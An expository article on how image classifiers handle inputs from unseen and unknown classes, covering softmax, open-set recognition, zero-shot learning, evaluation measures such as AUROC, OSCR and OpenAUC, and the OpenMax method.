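# Graceful degradation of classifiers on unseen classes, and the role of zero-shot methods

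## Seen, unseen and unknown classes, and what graceful degradation means

An image classifier assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, which it learns from labelled examples. In the usual laboratory test, every new picture also belongs to a class on the list. In real use, the classifier will eventually meet pictures that don't. Graceful degradation means keeping the loss of performance small, gradual and visible as inputs move away from the training data. Researchers have tried letting the classifier decline to answer, letting it give a broader answer, and retraining it. They have also tried zero-shot classification, which assigns inputs to classes for which the system has only a name, a set of attributes or a text description.

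Ecologists use software to sort photographs from automatic cameras left in the bush. *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues, 2025) describes SpeciesNet as the largest such classifier. SpeciesNet learned about 2,000 species from more than 60 million images and cannot identify a species missing from them. To study the problem on a smaller scale, Huo and colleagues trained a classifier on ten classes of African animal, including elephant, lion, hyena, buffalo and wildebeest, and then tested it on zebras, giraffes, baboons and aardvarks. None of the ten classes fits a zebra, but an ordinary classifier will pick one anyway because of how its last step of arithmetic works.

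### From image to probabilities

A neural network first turns the image into a long list of numbers, its features. The final layer holds one set of weights per class. It multiplies the features by those weights and adds up the results, which gives each class a raw score called a logit. Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function then converts them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_N)]

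Here z_i is the logit of class i and N is the number of classes. The denominator is the sum of all the numerators, so the N probabilities sum to one whatever the picture shows, and no probability is left for "none of these". The top class always has a probability of at least 1/N.

Suppose a zebra photograph produces logits of 4 for wildebeest, 2 for buffalo and 1 for hyena, ignoring the other seven classes. Softmax gives about 84%, 11% and 4%. If another picture matches all three animals far less well and every logit drops by five, the probabilities stay the same because the common factor cancels. Softmax keeps the differences between logits but discards their overall level, which is one place where evidence of unfamiliarity could have appeared. Doubling the original logits raises wildebeest to 98%. Real networks may produce such large logits on unfamiliar inputs. *TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne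 and Teh, 2026) cites earlier work on networks built from ReLU units, a common component that passes positive values through and sets negative ones to zero. Far from the training data, such networks tend to continue their existing linear trends, so their outputs grow more extreme on inputs where they should be more cautious.

The 84% is best read as the probability that the animal is a wildebeest, given that it is one of the listed animals, though people rarely read it that way.

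In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult tested a network trained to recognise 1,000 classes of object. It labelled a fish from outside those classes "hammerhead shark" with a probability of 0.25, compared with 0.57 for a real hammerhead, so a cut-off between the two would have caught the mistake. The same cut-off would have accepted an artificial image built to fool the network, which scored 0.98 as a hammerhead but looked nothing like one. Bendale and Boult found that only a small fraction of unknown inputs get the very low probabilities one would hope for. Their replacement for softmax, OpenMax, does not require the listed classes to share the whole probability, which leaves room for an "unknown" answer. Their verdict on plain softmax looks a little harsh for newer networks. In Huo and colleagues' African test, a random familiar animal got a higher top probability than a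 random unfamiliar one about 93% of the time, although the classifier's answer does not use this difference.

### Three groups of classes

How a classifier can handle the zebra depends on the information it has about that class. A seen class has labelled examples in the training data. An unseen class has none, but the classifier has its name or a description. For an unknown class, the classifier has neither examples nor a name or description. These categories depend only on the classifier's information, so the same animal can move between them. The zebra starts out unknown to the ten-class system. It becomes unseen if someone supplies the description "a horse with black and white stripes" and the system can use words, and seen if someone adds labelled zebra photographs to the training data.

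*Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) makes the same distinctions under different names, adapted from former US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld's remark about "known knowns". It adds a fourth category for training pictures labelled only as "not one of ours".

| Group | What the classifier has | Geng and colleagues' name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | Labelled examples | Known known | Wildebeest |
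| Unseen | A name or description, no labelled examples | Unknown known | Zebra, once described |
| Unknown | Neither | Unknown unknown | Zebra, before that |
| Labelled negatives | Examples marked only as "other" | Known unknown | Empty grassland |

Different research fields test different combinations of these classes. Ordinary classification tests only seen classes, and its score is closed-set accuracy. Zero-shot learning in its original form tests only unseen classes, which Geng and colleagues call restrictive, since in practice nobody knows in advance which group the next input will come from. Generalized zero-shot learning therefore tests both seen and unseen classes, and the classifier must choose among all of them. Open-set recognition tests seen and unknown classes, and the classifier must label inputs from seen classes and reject inputs from unknown ones.

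The borders between these categories are less sharp than the table suggests, because few classifiers are now trained from scratch. Huo and colleagues trained only a small two-layer classifier on top of a frozen BioCLIP 2, a large image encoder for living things. The zebra was an unknown class for the small classifier, but the encoder had very probably been trained on images of zebras. The problem is worse for models trained on much of the web. To find insects that no such model had learned, *TerraIncognita* (Chiranjeevi, Zaremehrjerdi and colleagues, 2025) used new photographs from light traps in Central and South America. Even so, the paper claims only that the training data almost certainly contained few or no labelled images of these species.

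### New animals, and familiar animals in a new light

A picture can also look strange while showing a familiar class. Huo and colleagues mention night-time infrared photographs, which look quite unlike the daylight pictures a classifier was trained on. If the training pictures included leopards, rejecting an infrared photograph of a leopard would be an error.

Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, separate the two situations formally. Write X for the input and Y for its label. Under covariate shift the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the relation of label to input, P(Y|X), stays put. Their example is a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, when the training dogs sat in front of grass. Under semantic shift P(Y|X) itself changes, as when a classifier of cats and dogs receives a fox. (Read strictly, this would also cover a mere change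 in labelling rules, but new classes are the case they have in mind.)

A classifier should still label the dog in the raincoat "dog", but it should not give the fox that label. Appearance is a poor guide to the difference, since a fox in daylight may look more like the training dogs than the dog in the raincoat does. Out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs from outside the distribution the model learned or is meant for, can therefore fail if it measures any kind of difference from the training data. Tamang and colleagues want a model to minimise the sum of its risks under both shifts, which is a sensible target but doesn't show how to reduce both risks together.

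### Where the term comes from

Hardware engineers were the first to use the phrase "graceful degradation". According to Parhami, in *From Defects to Failures*, the term "fault-tolerant computing" came into use in the mid-1960s. By 1973, Neumann, Goldberg and colleagues were writing of "graceful degradation of performance" in *A Study of Fault-Tolerant Computing*. They meant that a machine that loses some of its hardware keeps part of its service running, perhaps at reduced capacity, an outcome between fully tolerating the fault and failing completely.

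Parhami treats degradation as a separate stage between malfunction and failure, and illustrates it with a car that is losing brake fluid. During degradation, the driver notices that the pedal needs more force than usual. Failure occurs when the car does not stop in time. A softmax classifier gives at best a weak version of the pedal's warning, through a top probability that sometimes drops.

*Specifying graceful degradation* (Herlihy and Wing, 1991) turned the idea into a method for specifying programs. A program meets its preferred specification as long as conditions allow. When its environment forces it to satisfy only weaker constraints, it may also show behaviour that is "undesired but tolerated". The designer must specify this weaker behaviour in advance, whereas an ordinary classifier has no such second specification.

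Dymond (2021), in *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields*, applies the term to machine learning, citing Herlihy and Wing. Dymond defines it as "optimising the drop in performance" of a model as it processes data further from its training distribution, where "optimising" means minimising the damage. He expects errors on unfamiliar data, but is concerned that models make them with high confidence and no warning, as well as with the size of the drop. One weakness of the definition is that the infrared leopard and the zebra are both "further from the training distribution", and a single measure of distance cannot be used to decide which of the two a system should still try to name.

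A recent method brings back something like the second specification. TrustMix takes a finished model and asks the user to state a fallback prediction for inputs on which the model deserves no trust. In its general form the output is a weighted average:

p(y|x) = T(x) · p_model(y|x) + [1 − T(x)] · p_fallback(y|x)

The weight T(x) lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how far the input's features are from those of the training data. By design, it never rises as that distance grows, and it approaches zero in the limit. Ziomek and colleagues observe that a novelty score alone can indicate when to stop trusting a model, but not what to predict instead. For classifiers, they blend logits instead of probabilities and then apply softmax over the same class list as before. TrustMix can therefore lower a classifier's confidence when the input is a zebra, which makes the failure easier to notice, but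 the classifier still cannot output "zebra" or "none of these".

### Passive and active responses

Dymond sorts the possible responses by whether the model changes after deployment. In a passive approach, it does not. His running example is a drone that surveys a coast after a tsunami. The drone might report that a scene is outside what it can classify and recommend that people catalogue the area by hand. It might use a zero-shot method to name types of vehicle for which it has descriptions but no pictures. Or it might give a partial answer, reporting that land is flooded but not what kind of land is under the water.

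Uncertainty is hard to report because a classifier can be unsure for two reasons. A blurred photograph may be ambiguous between a buffalo and a wildebeest. Dymond, following common usage, calls this aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training data, as with the zebra. Both can produce the same even split of softmax probabilities, so the probabilities alone may not show whether the classifier needs a sharper image or a new class.

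Active approaches update the model. An operator may label the inputs it had trouble classifying, or engineers may adapt it to a new environment or train it from the start to learn new tasks from a few examples. Such a system can regain full function in its new environment, which Dymond does not expect of a passive one. However, it needs continuing maintenance, and each update complicates the checks that deployed software has to pass. A network that learns new material can also lose what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

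### Two meanings of "known unknowns"

Dymond also asks which responses work on which kinds of novelty, using terms that are easy to confuse. His known unknowns are types of unfamiliar data that someone can anticipate, and his unknown unknowns are those that nobody did. He writes that zero-shot classification "clearly only works on known unknowns", because someone has to think of zebras before anyone can describe one to the system. Signals of uncertainty often still work on unknown unknowns. Coarser answers do too, to a lesser extent, since a classifier with no class for pigeons may still answer "bird". Retraining can also work if an operator is available who can label the new thing correctly.

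In open-set recognition, "known unknowns" usually means something else. Bendale and Boult use it for uninteresting objects that one can gather and train on as an "other" class. Geng and colleagues use it for labelled negatives such as background images, as does *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). In this sense, a known unknown comes with training pictures and needs no meaningful name. The class that Dymond's zero-shot system can handle has a name but no pictures, and Geng and colleagues call such classes "unknown knowns".

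Other writers use "known unknowns" differently. In *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), they are unfamiliar inputs that a model cannot predict confidently, so the term depends on how the model behaves. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term for a model's awareness that further classes may exist. Dymond's usage also shifts when he reviews experiments. There he counts new classes that resemble the training classes as known unknowns and very different ones as unknown unknowns, although whether a class resembles the training classes is separate from whether anyone foresaw it. The terms "seen", "unseen" and "unknown" avoid most of this confusion.

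### The price on familiar classes

A model can score well on novel species by refusing to name any species at all. Chiranjeevi and colleagues asked twelve vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, to identify insects and to answer "Unknown" when unsure. Claude 3 Opus withheld a species name on 87.76% of the images of novel species, but also on every image of a known species. Grok 2 Vision and Llama 4 Maverick, which almost never named a species for known insects, had the same 87.76% on novel ones, so this appears to be the score for answering "Unknown" to everything. GPT-4.1 named a species for 61% of the known images and withheld one on only 55% of the novel images. The 61% overstates how well it did on known insects, because this measure counts any species name as a success, and GPT-4.1 scored zero for naming the correct species.

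Familiar things are also more common than unfamiliar ones, as Geng and colleagues point out, so a small drop in accuracy on them can cancel a large gain on unfamiliar ones. Suppose 95 of every 100 camera-trap photographs show seen species. If a method lowers accuracy on those by two percentage points, it misclassifies about two more photographs, and it must correctly handle two more of the remaining five to keep the same total correct. Missing an unseen species may matter more than mislabelling a seen one, but then the evaluator has to specify how much more.

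Every response to unseen classes can reduce accuracy on seen ones. A threshold strict enough to reject zebras will also reject some badly lit wildebeest. Added class names compete with the existing ones, a coarser answer may replace a precise one that would have been right, and retraining can make the model forget what it had learned. How much accuracy does each response lose on seen classes, and what does it gain in return?

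## How the loss of accuracy is measured

A user who adds a rejection threshold or extra class names wants to know how many inputs from known classes the classifier will now fail to name correctly. Research papers often report a summary measure instead, and the choice of measure can change which of two methods looks better.

### Closed-set accuracy

Closed-set accuracy covers seen inputs only:

closed-set accuracy = correctly named seen inputs / all seen inputs

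Per-sample accuracy on seen classes is the share of all inputs that the classifier gets right, and it can be high even when the classifier does badly on one class. Per-class accuracy is the average of the accuracies of the separate classes. Suppose 900 photographs show wildebeest and 100 show hyenas, and the classifier gets 890 wildebeest and 10 hyenas right. Its per-sample accuracy is 90%, but its per-class accuracy is 54%. Changpinyo, Chao and colleagues (2018) distinguish the two measures in *Classifier and Exemplar Synthesis for Zero-Shot Learning*. They found per-sample accuracy the more optimistic of the two on ImageNet, a large photograph collection whose classes differ greatly in size.

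A classifier that calls every zebra a wildebeest can still have perfect closed-set accuracy.

### Precision, recall and the share of novel inputs

Rejection methods typically assign each input a familiarity score, such as the top softmax probability, and output no label if the score is below a threshold. Suppose the classifier above also receives 1,000 inputs from unknown classes. A low threshold accepts 950 of the inputs from seen classes, 880 of them correctly labeled, and 400 of those from unknown classes. A high threshold accepts 800 inputs from seen classes, 780 of them correctly labeled, and 100 from unknown classes.

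| | No threshold | Loose | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen inputs, right name | 900 | 880 | 780 |
| Seen inputs, wrong name | 100 | 70 | 20 |
| Seen inputs, rejected | 0 | 50 | 200 |
| Unknown inputs accepted (of 1,000) | 1,000 | 400 | 100 |
| Accepted answers that are right | 45% | 65% | 87% |
| The same, with only 10 unknown inputs | 89% | 92% | 97% |

The fifth row gives the precision of the accepted answers. Its usual companion is recall:

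precision = right accepted answers / all accepted answers

recall = right accepted answers / all seen inputs

Moving from the loose threshold to the strict one raises precision from 65% to 87% and lowers recall from 88% to 78%. Some evaluators measure accuracy only on the seen inputs that the classifier accepts. This accuracy rises from 93% to 97.5%, because the strict threshold rejects a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. Someone who saw only this increase would think the strict threshold had helped the seen classes, although the classifier now correctly names 100 fewer inputs from those classes.

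The last row of the table uses the same classifier and thresholds, and only the number of unknown inputs changes, from 1,000 to 10. The loose threshold accepts four of them and the strict one accepts one. Precision rises to 92% with the loose threshold and 97% with the strict one, so a published precision is hard to interpret without knowing the proportion of unknown inputs in the test.

The mix can also decide which threshold is better. The F-score combines precision and recall:

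F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The strict threshold scores higher with 1,000 unknown inputs (0.82 against 0.75), but the loose one scores higher with 10 (0.90 against 0.87). The order changes because tightening the threshold loses ten right answers for every 100 seen inputs but stops the classifier from wrongly naming 30 of every 100 unknown inputs. If all mistakes matter equally, tightening helps only when more than a quarter of all inputs are unknown. The loose threshold leads to fewer mistakes than no threshold once unknown inputs pass about 3%. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *OpenAUC*, point out that the share of unknown inputs is not available during training.

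They also prove that the F-score can stay the same when a classifier rejects fewer unknown inputs. For example, a classifier might call a buffalo a wildebeest and correctly reject a zebra. If it instead rejected the buffalo and called the zebra a wildebeest, the F-score would not change, because the number of false wildebeest would stay the same and the classifier would miss the buffalo either way. In the loose case above, 70 such swaps would raise the number of accepted unknown inputs from 400 to 470 and leave the F-score at 0.75. With enough errors to swap, a classifier could accept every unknown input and keep the same F-score.

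Some papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the whole precision-recall curve. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) compares such curves for algorithms from an advertising contest. The algorithm with the largest area was the best at almost no level of recall. Two others had equal areas, but only one of them could reach a precision above 0.5. Plots of accuracy against the confidence threshold can also mislead. When Dhamija and colleagues squared every confidence score of one classifier, its curve appeared to improve, although squaring leaves the inputs' ranking by confidence unchanged.

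### AUROC and the false-positive rate at 95% retention

Two rates describe how well a familiarity score separates the groups. At a threshold θ they are:

retention(θ) = accepted seen inputs / all seen inputs

FPR(θ) = accepted unknown inputs / all unknown inputs

Papers usually call the first the true-positive rate and the second the false-positive rate. As θ falls, both rise from zero to one, and AUROC is the area under the curve of retention against FPR. It also has a simpler form. If s(x) is the familiarity score of an input,

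AUROC = P[s(seen input) > s(unknown input)]

for one randomly chosen input from each group. A useless score gives 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1. The 93% that Huo and colleagues found on African animals is an AUROC of 0.93. Each rate uses only one group, so the share of novel inputs has no effect.

AUROC does not measure whether the classifier names the class correctly. Confidently calling a buffalo a hyena does not lower it, because the buffalo belongs to a known class and its score is high. A high AUROC also does not guarantee good performance at the threshold someone will use. Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, trained networks to tell dog breeds apart and tested them with devices, vehicles and food as the unknown classes. With one of these networks, using the largest logit as the score gave an AUROC of 0.979,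 compared with 0.954 for OpenMax. But when they set the threshold to accept 1% of unknown inputs, OpenMax correctly identified the breed of 59% of the dogs and the largest-logit method 50%. At 10%, both identified about 67%. Bisgin and colleagues "vigorously discourage" the use of AUROC to judge open-set recognition.

The false-positive rate at 95% retention, often written FPR95, fixes one point on the curve:

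FPR95 = FPR(θ), with θ set so that retention(θ) = 0.95

The loose threshold in the example keeps exactly 950 of 1,000 seen inputs, so FPR95 is 40%. The 95% is the share of seen inputs accepted, whether or not the classifier names them correctly. The classifier would have named 20 of the 50 rejected inputs correctly, so recall is two points below closed-set accuracy. If the classifier would have named all 50 correctly, the gap would be five points with the same FPR95.

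### The open-set classification rate curve

Dhamija and colleagues proposed a curve that does check the names. The open-set classification rate curve, or OSCR, keeps FPR on the horizontal axis and replaces retention with the correct classification rate:

CCR(θ) = seen inputs with the right name and a score of at least θ / all seen inputs

This is the recall defined earlier, measured at every threshold. In the example it is 0.78 at an FPR of 0.10, 0.88 at 0.40 and 0.90 at 1. The right-hand end of the curve always equals closed-set accuracy, because the lowest threshold rejects nothing. At any point further left, the drop in height from that end is the loss on seen classes, and the horizontal position is the fraction of unknown inputs still accepted. The share of unknown inputs in the test data does not affect either axis.

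The curve can fall steeply as the threshold is tightened to accept fewer unknown inputs. Dhamija and colleagues trained a network to classify handwritten digits and then tested it on characters from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. With a threshold that accepted 10% of those characters, the network still classified 90% of the digits correctly. This dropped to 8% of the digits when the threshold accepted 1% of the characters, and to none when it accepted 0.1%.

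The curve does not separate rejections from wrong names, because CCR counts both as failures. At the strict threshold, the classifier fails on 220 seen inputs, rejecting 200 and misnaming 20. The two kinds of failure may have very different consequences.

Many papers reduce the curve to the area under it. Bisgin and colleagues object that some methods give many inputs a score of 1, to within machine precision. No threshold can separate those inputs, so the curve stops before it reaches low FPRs, and the areas for different methods cover different ranges. The area also doesn't help in choosing a threshold. Bisgin and colleagues prefer to read off CCR at fixed FPRs, such as 0.1%, 1% and 10%.

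### OpenAUC

Wang and colleagues wanted a single number that a training procedure could optimise, and they found a convenient form for the area. OpenAUC takes one random seen input and one random unknown input, and asks for two things at once:

OpenAUC = P[the seen input gets the right name, and s(seen input) > s(unknown input)]

Multiplying or adding closed-set accuracy and AUROC does not give OpenAUC. Suppose two classifiers each have an accuracy of 0.9 and an AUROC of 0.9. If all of the first classifier's wrongly ranked pairs involve seen inputs that it misclassifies, its OpenAUC is 0.9, whereas if all of the second's involve seen inputs that it classifies correctly, its OpenAUC is 0.8. The second classifier is less useful because its threshold rejects correct answers. Wang and colleagues prove the general result by swapping the scores of a correctly classified input and a misclassified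 one.

Under the same definition, OpenAUC can never exceed AUROC, because it adds a condition, so comparing the two gives a quick check on published results. *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (Berti, Pasquale and Natale, 2026) reports an OSCR area of 63.6% for a classifier of dives with an AUROC of 58.9%, so its calculation must differ from this one. Bisgin and colleagues had already complained that papers give OSCR areas without explaining the calculation.

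OpenAUC still averages over thresholds that nobody would choose. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of self-driving cars, which must detect nearly all unknown objects. They suggest measuring the area under the curve only at low false-positive rates, though this is harder to optimise.

### Seen and unseen classes on one list

Once unseen classes have names, rejection is no longer enough, and the classifier has to name them as well. Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition*, separate four accuracies. Each depends on where the inputs come from and which names the classifier may use:

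- A(S→S): seen inputs, seen names only. This is closed-set accuracy.
- A(S→all): seen inputs, with seen and unseen names competing.
- A(U→U): unseen inputs, unseen names only.
- A(U→all): unseen inputs, with all names competing.

The difference A(S→S) − A(S→all) is the accuracy lost on seen classes when the unseen names are added to the list. Chao and colleagues tested an early method that recognises animals from their attributes, with 40 seen and 10 unseen classes. Accuracy on seen animals fell from 78.5% to 77.9% when the unseen names were added. Accuracy on unseen animals fell from 51.1% to 2.4% when the seen names were added, because the method gave nearly all of these animals seen names.

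A plain average of 77.9% and 2.4% is 40%, which is a generous mark for a method that almost never recognises an unseen animal. The harmonic mean is harsher on imbalance:

H = 2 × A(S→all) × A(U→all) / [A(S→all) + A(U→all)]

Here H, the harmonic mean of seen and unseen accuracy, is 4.7%. Changpinyo and colleagues nevertheless warn that H depends heavily on how strongly a method favours seen classes, which a user can easily adjust. For one method on the animal data, such an adjustment raised unseen accuracy from 7.7% to 52.7% and lowered seen accuracy from 84.6% to 76.4%. H rose from 14.1% to 62.4%, although the change would be a loss for someone who cares mainly about the seen classes.

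The seen-unseen accuracy curve shows the whole exchange. Chao and colleagues subtract a constant from the scores of all seen classes and plot A(S→all) against A(U→all) as the constant varies. The area under that curve is AUSUC:

AUSUC = ∫ A(S→all) dA(U→all)

At one end of the curve, the classifier assigns every input to a seen class, so seen accuracy equals A(S→S) and unseen accuracy is zero. At the other end, it assigns every input to an unseen class, and unseen accuracy equals A(U→U). The curve stays within a rectangle with sides A(S→S) and A(U→U). A low area under the curve can therefore come from poor classification within either group as well as from confusion between the groups, and the area alone is not enough to identify the cause.

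AUSUC and H can disagree even after the adjustment. When Changpinyo and colleagues added a step to one method to improve the class descriptions, its AUSUC on the animal data rose from 0.454 to 0.481, but its adjusted H fell from 59.6% to 58.9%. They recommend reporting both measures. I would also report the two accuracies, since any evaluator must compute them.

### The harmonic mean in prompt tuning

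Work on vision-language models also reports a harmonic mean, but of different accuracies. Prompt tuning adapts these models by learning a few extra tokens to place around the class names, leaving the rest of the model fixed. Researchers usually test the adapted model on seen and unseen classes separately, so their harmonic mean combines A(S→S) with A(U→U). With accuracies of 0.9 and 0.7, it is 2 × 0.9 × 0.7 / 1.6, or about 0.79. To get those accuracies in practice, someone would have to sort the inputs into seen and unseen classes before giving them to the model.

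*OpenworldAUC* (Hua, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sets three requirements for a better measure. It should assess detection, meaning whether the system can tell if an input belongs to the seen or unseen group, and classification within each group. It should also stay the same when the ratio of seen to unseen inputs changes.

| Measure | Detection | Classification | Unaffected by the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
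| Harmonic mean, within groups | No | Yes | Yes |
| Overall accuracy | Partly | Yes | No |
| AUROC | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenworldAUC | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Hua and colleagues' proof that the harmonic mean does not measure detection needs only one input. Suppose a model scores a wildebeest photograph 4 for wildebeest and 2 for buffalo, both seen classes, and 3 for the unseen class zebra. It correctly picks wildebeest from the full list. If both seen scores fall by 2, wildebeest still beats buffalo, so A(S→S), A(U→U) and the harmonic mean are unchanged, but zebra now has the highest score on the full list. The same change can be made to any model that gets at least one such input right, so every such model has a worse counterpart with the same harmonic mean. The proof does not show how often this happens in practice, but Hua and colleagues also found that methods built to raise the harmonic mean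 often detect poorly.

Overall accuracy, the share of all inputs that get the right name from the full list, does register this mistake. Its weakness is the ratio:

overall accuracy = (share of seen inputs) × A(S→all) + (share of unseen inputs) × A(U→all)

Overall accuracy depends on the mix of inputs from seen and unseen classes. If one model scores 0.85 on seen and 0.45 on unseen inputs, and another scores 0.80 and 0.60, the second has the higher overall accuracy on an even mix, 0.70 to 0.65. When 95% of inputs are seen, the first has the higher accuracy, 0.83 to 0.79. This dependence is a good reason to keep overall accuracy out of general rankings, but it makes the measure useful to someone who knows the ratio at their own site and minds all errors equally.

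OpenworldAUC extends OpenAUC by requiring a right name for the novel input too. For one random seen input and one random unseen input,

OpenworldAUC = P[the seen input gets the right name within its group, s(seen input) > s(unseen input), and the unseen input gets the right name within its group]

With accuracies of 0.9 and 0.7, an AUROC of 0.9 and independent errors, OpenworldAUC is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.57. If the errors are related, it can range from 0.53 to 0.63. If detection fell to chance, OpenworldAUC would drop to about 0.32 with independent errors, while the harmonic mean of the two accuracies would stay at 0.79.

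However, poor detection accounts for only 0.06 of the gap between 0.79 and 0.57. The other 0.16 comes from the change of formula, because OpenworldAUC multiplies the two accuracies, while the harmonic mean averages them. Even perfect detection would therefore give only 0.63. OpenworldAUC is useful for comparing models, but a score of 0.57 does not mean that the model handles 57% of inputs correctly.

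Hua and colleagues also derive a guarantee for unseen classes. If OpenworldAUC equals u, and the system fails on a fraction m of seen inputs by misnaming them or sending them to the wrong group, then it handles at least a fraction 1 − (1 − u)/m of unseen inputs correctly. With u at 0.57, this bound is above zero only if m exceeds 0.43, so it guarantees nothing for a system that does well on seen classes.

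A more basic problem is that the harmonic mean and OpenworldAUC can both stay the same when accuracy on seen classes falls. In this example, neither would change if accuracy fell from 0.9 to 0.7 on seen classes and rose from 0.7 to 0.9 on unseen ones.

### Measuring the loss on seen classes

The direct measure is a subtraction, using the same seen test inputs both times:

loss on seen classes = accuracy before the change − accuracy after the change

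After the change, an input counts as correctly classified only if the classifier accepts it and gives it the right name. For a rejection threshold, the loss is closed-set accuracy minus CCR, or 2 points for the loose threshold and 12 for the strict one. For added class names, the loss is A(S→S) − A(S→all), or 0.6 points for the attribute method. Neither loss depends on the share of novel inputs. A classifier that ignores novelty has a loss of zero, so the loss should be reported with the false-positive rate for rejection or A(U→all) for naming.

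When a classifier is retrained, the baseline accuracy has to come from the old model. The retrained model's OSCR curve ends at its own closed-set accuracy, so it does not show any accuracy lost during retraining. For example, Berti and colleagues added an "unknown" output to a video classifier and trained it on clips from outside the listed actions. On a set of two-person interactions, AUROC improved from 74.7% to 80.3%, but closed-set accuracy fell from 95.1% to 85.7%, a loss that AUROC alone would not have shown.

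Detecting a small loss of accuracy requires a large test set. At 90% accuracy on 1,000 inputs, the standard error is about one percentage point, so accuracy measured on two separate test sets could differ by that much by chance. Testing the model on the same inputs before and after retraining removes part of this noise and shows which answers changed. The retrained model might correct 30 old mistakes and make 50 new ones, for a net loss of two percentage points.

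A threshold can withhold a wrong name but cannot correct it. The strict threshold reduces the wrong names on seen inputs from 100 to 20 and leaves 200 inputs without an answer, 120 of which the classifier had identified correctly. If an ecologist reviews those 200 photographs, the main loss is the time spent on review. If nobody does, the 120 correct identifications are lost. This difference depends on the system around the classifier and is not reflected in any of these measures.

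## Rejecting inputs from unknown classes

Some rejection methods compute a familiarity score from a trained classifier without changing it, so they lower accuracy on seen classes only by rejecting inputs the classifier would have labeled correctly. Others recompute the class scores or retrain the network, which can change the predicted label for an input from a seen class before any rejection threshold is applied.

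### Open space risk

Scheirer and colleagues gave open-set recognition its formal definition in 2013. They built it on open space risk, the risk of naming inputs that lie far from all the training examples. Imagine each photograph as a point on a sheet of paper, with the wildebeest in one cluster and the hyenas in another. A classifier that draws a straight line between the clusters calls everything on one side a wildebeest, to the edge of the sheet and beyond, though the wildebeest photographs cover only a small patch. Scheirer and colleagues compare volumes:

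open space risk = volume of open space that gets a class name / total volume that gets a class name

Open space is the region far from the training examples, and a large outer boundary keeps both volumes finite. The classifier should then minimise a sum:

open space risk + λ × error on seen classes

The constant λ sets the trade-off between the two. When λ is small, the classifier labels only inputs close to its training examples, so it rejects a wildebeest photographed from an odd angle along with the zebra. When λ is large, it behaves almost like an ordinary classifier.

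Bendale and Boult point out that the definition does not specify how to measure distance, or in which space. An infrared image of a leopard is far from a daylight one in raw pixels, but the two may be close together in the features of a trained network. In those features, however, a zebra may also be close to the wildebeest. It is then not in open space, so a method that relies on distance cannot reject it.

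### Thresholds on the largest probability or logit

The simplest method leaves the classifier and its features unchanged, and refuses to answer when the largest softmax probability falls below a threshold. Inputs that meet the threshold keep the label the classifier assigned.

A variant thresholds the largest logit instead, which keeps the overall level that softmax discards. Two pictures with top logits of 4 and −1 can have the same softmax probabilities, so a softmax threshold accepts or refuses both, while a logit threshold of 0 accepts only the first. If a picture scores 4 for wildebeest and 3.9 for buffalo, softmax splits the probability almost evenly, so a threshold of 60% refuses the picture but the logit threshold accepts it. Among inputs from seen classes, a logit threshold therefore refuses pictures that match every class weakly, while a softmax threshold refuses pictures that match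 two classes about equally well, which are also the ones the classifier most often gets wrong.

Neither rule limits open space risk. Bendale and Boult observe that raising the top logit also raises the top probability, however far the input moves from the training data. Softmax failed to reject the artificial hammerhead image for this reason.

### OpenMax

OpenMax replaces the softmax step with one that takes distance into account, using two things it prepares beforehand for each class.

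1. **Class means.** OpenMax takes the training images that the network classified correctly and averages their logits, class by class. Each image has a logit for every class on the list, so with 1,000 classes the mean for "hammerhead" is a list of 1,000 numbers. It captures the fact that hammerheads also score fairly high as great white sharks and very low as baseballs.
2. **Extreme-value fit.** It measures how far each of those images lies from its class mean and fits a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the largest distances only. Bendale and Boult used the largest 20. The fitted curve, W, converts a distance into a number between 0 and 1, and it comes close to 1 when an input lies further out than nearly all of the class's own images.
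3. **Reweighted scores.** For a new input, OpenMax ranks the classes by logit and revises the top α of them. The class at rank i, with logit v_i and distance d_i from its mean, gets the weight

   w_i = 1 − [(α − i)/α] × W_i(d_i)

   and its new logit is w_i × v_i. The fraction makes the correction strongest for the leading class.
4. **An unknown class.** Whatever the listed classes lose goes to an extra class:

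   v_unknown = Σ (1 − w_i) × v_i

5. **Decision.** Softmax runs over the N + 1 new logits. OpenMax rejects the input if "unknown" comes first, or if the winning probability is below a threshold.

The zebra in the earlier example has logits of 4, 2 and 1. If α is 3 and the zebra lies far enough from the means of both wildebeest and buffalo that W is 0.9 for each, the weights are 0.4, 0.7 and 1. The logits become 1.6, 1.4 and 1.0, and the unknown class gets the total reduction, 2.4 + 0.6 = 3.0, as its logit. After softmax, the unknown class has a probability of 63% and wildebeest has 16%.

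OpenMax does not change the trained features, but it can change the label of an input from a seen class as well as reject it. Suppose a wildebeest photograph scores 4 for wildebeest and 3.9 for buffalo. If it lies moderately far from the wildebeest mean (W = 0.3) but very close to the buffalo mean, its wildebeest score drops to 3.2 and OpenMax labels it buffalo. These label changes seem to have little effect on accuracy. Bisgin and colleagues tested a version that measures distance in the features just before the logits. With no inputs rejected, accuracy went from 67.8% to 69.0% on dog breeds and from 77.7% to 77.4% on a mixed set of classes. Rejections do more harm, because the extra class takes probability from all the others and OpenMax therefore rejects more inputs than softmax does at the same threshold.

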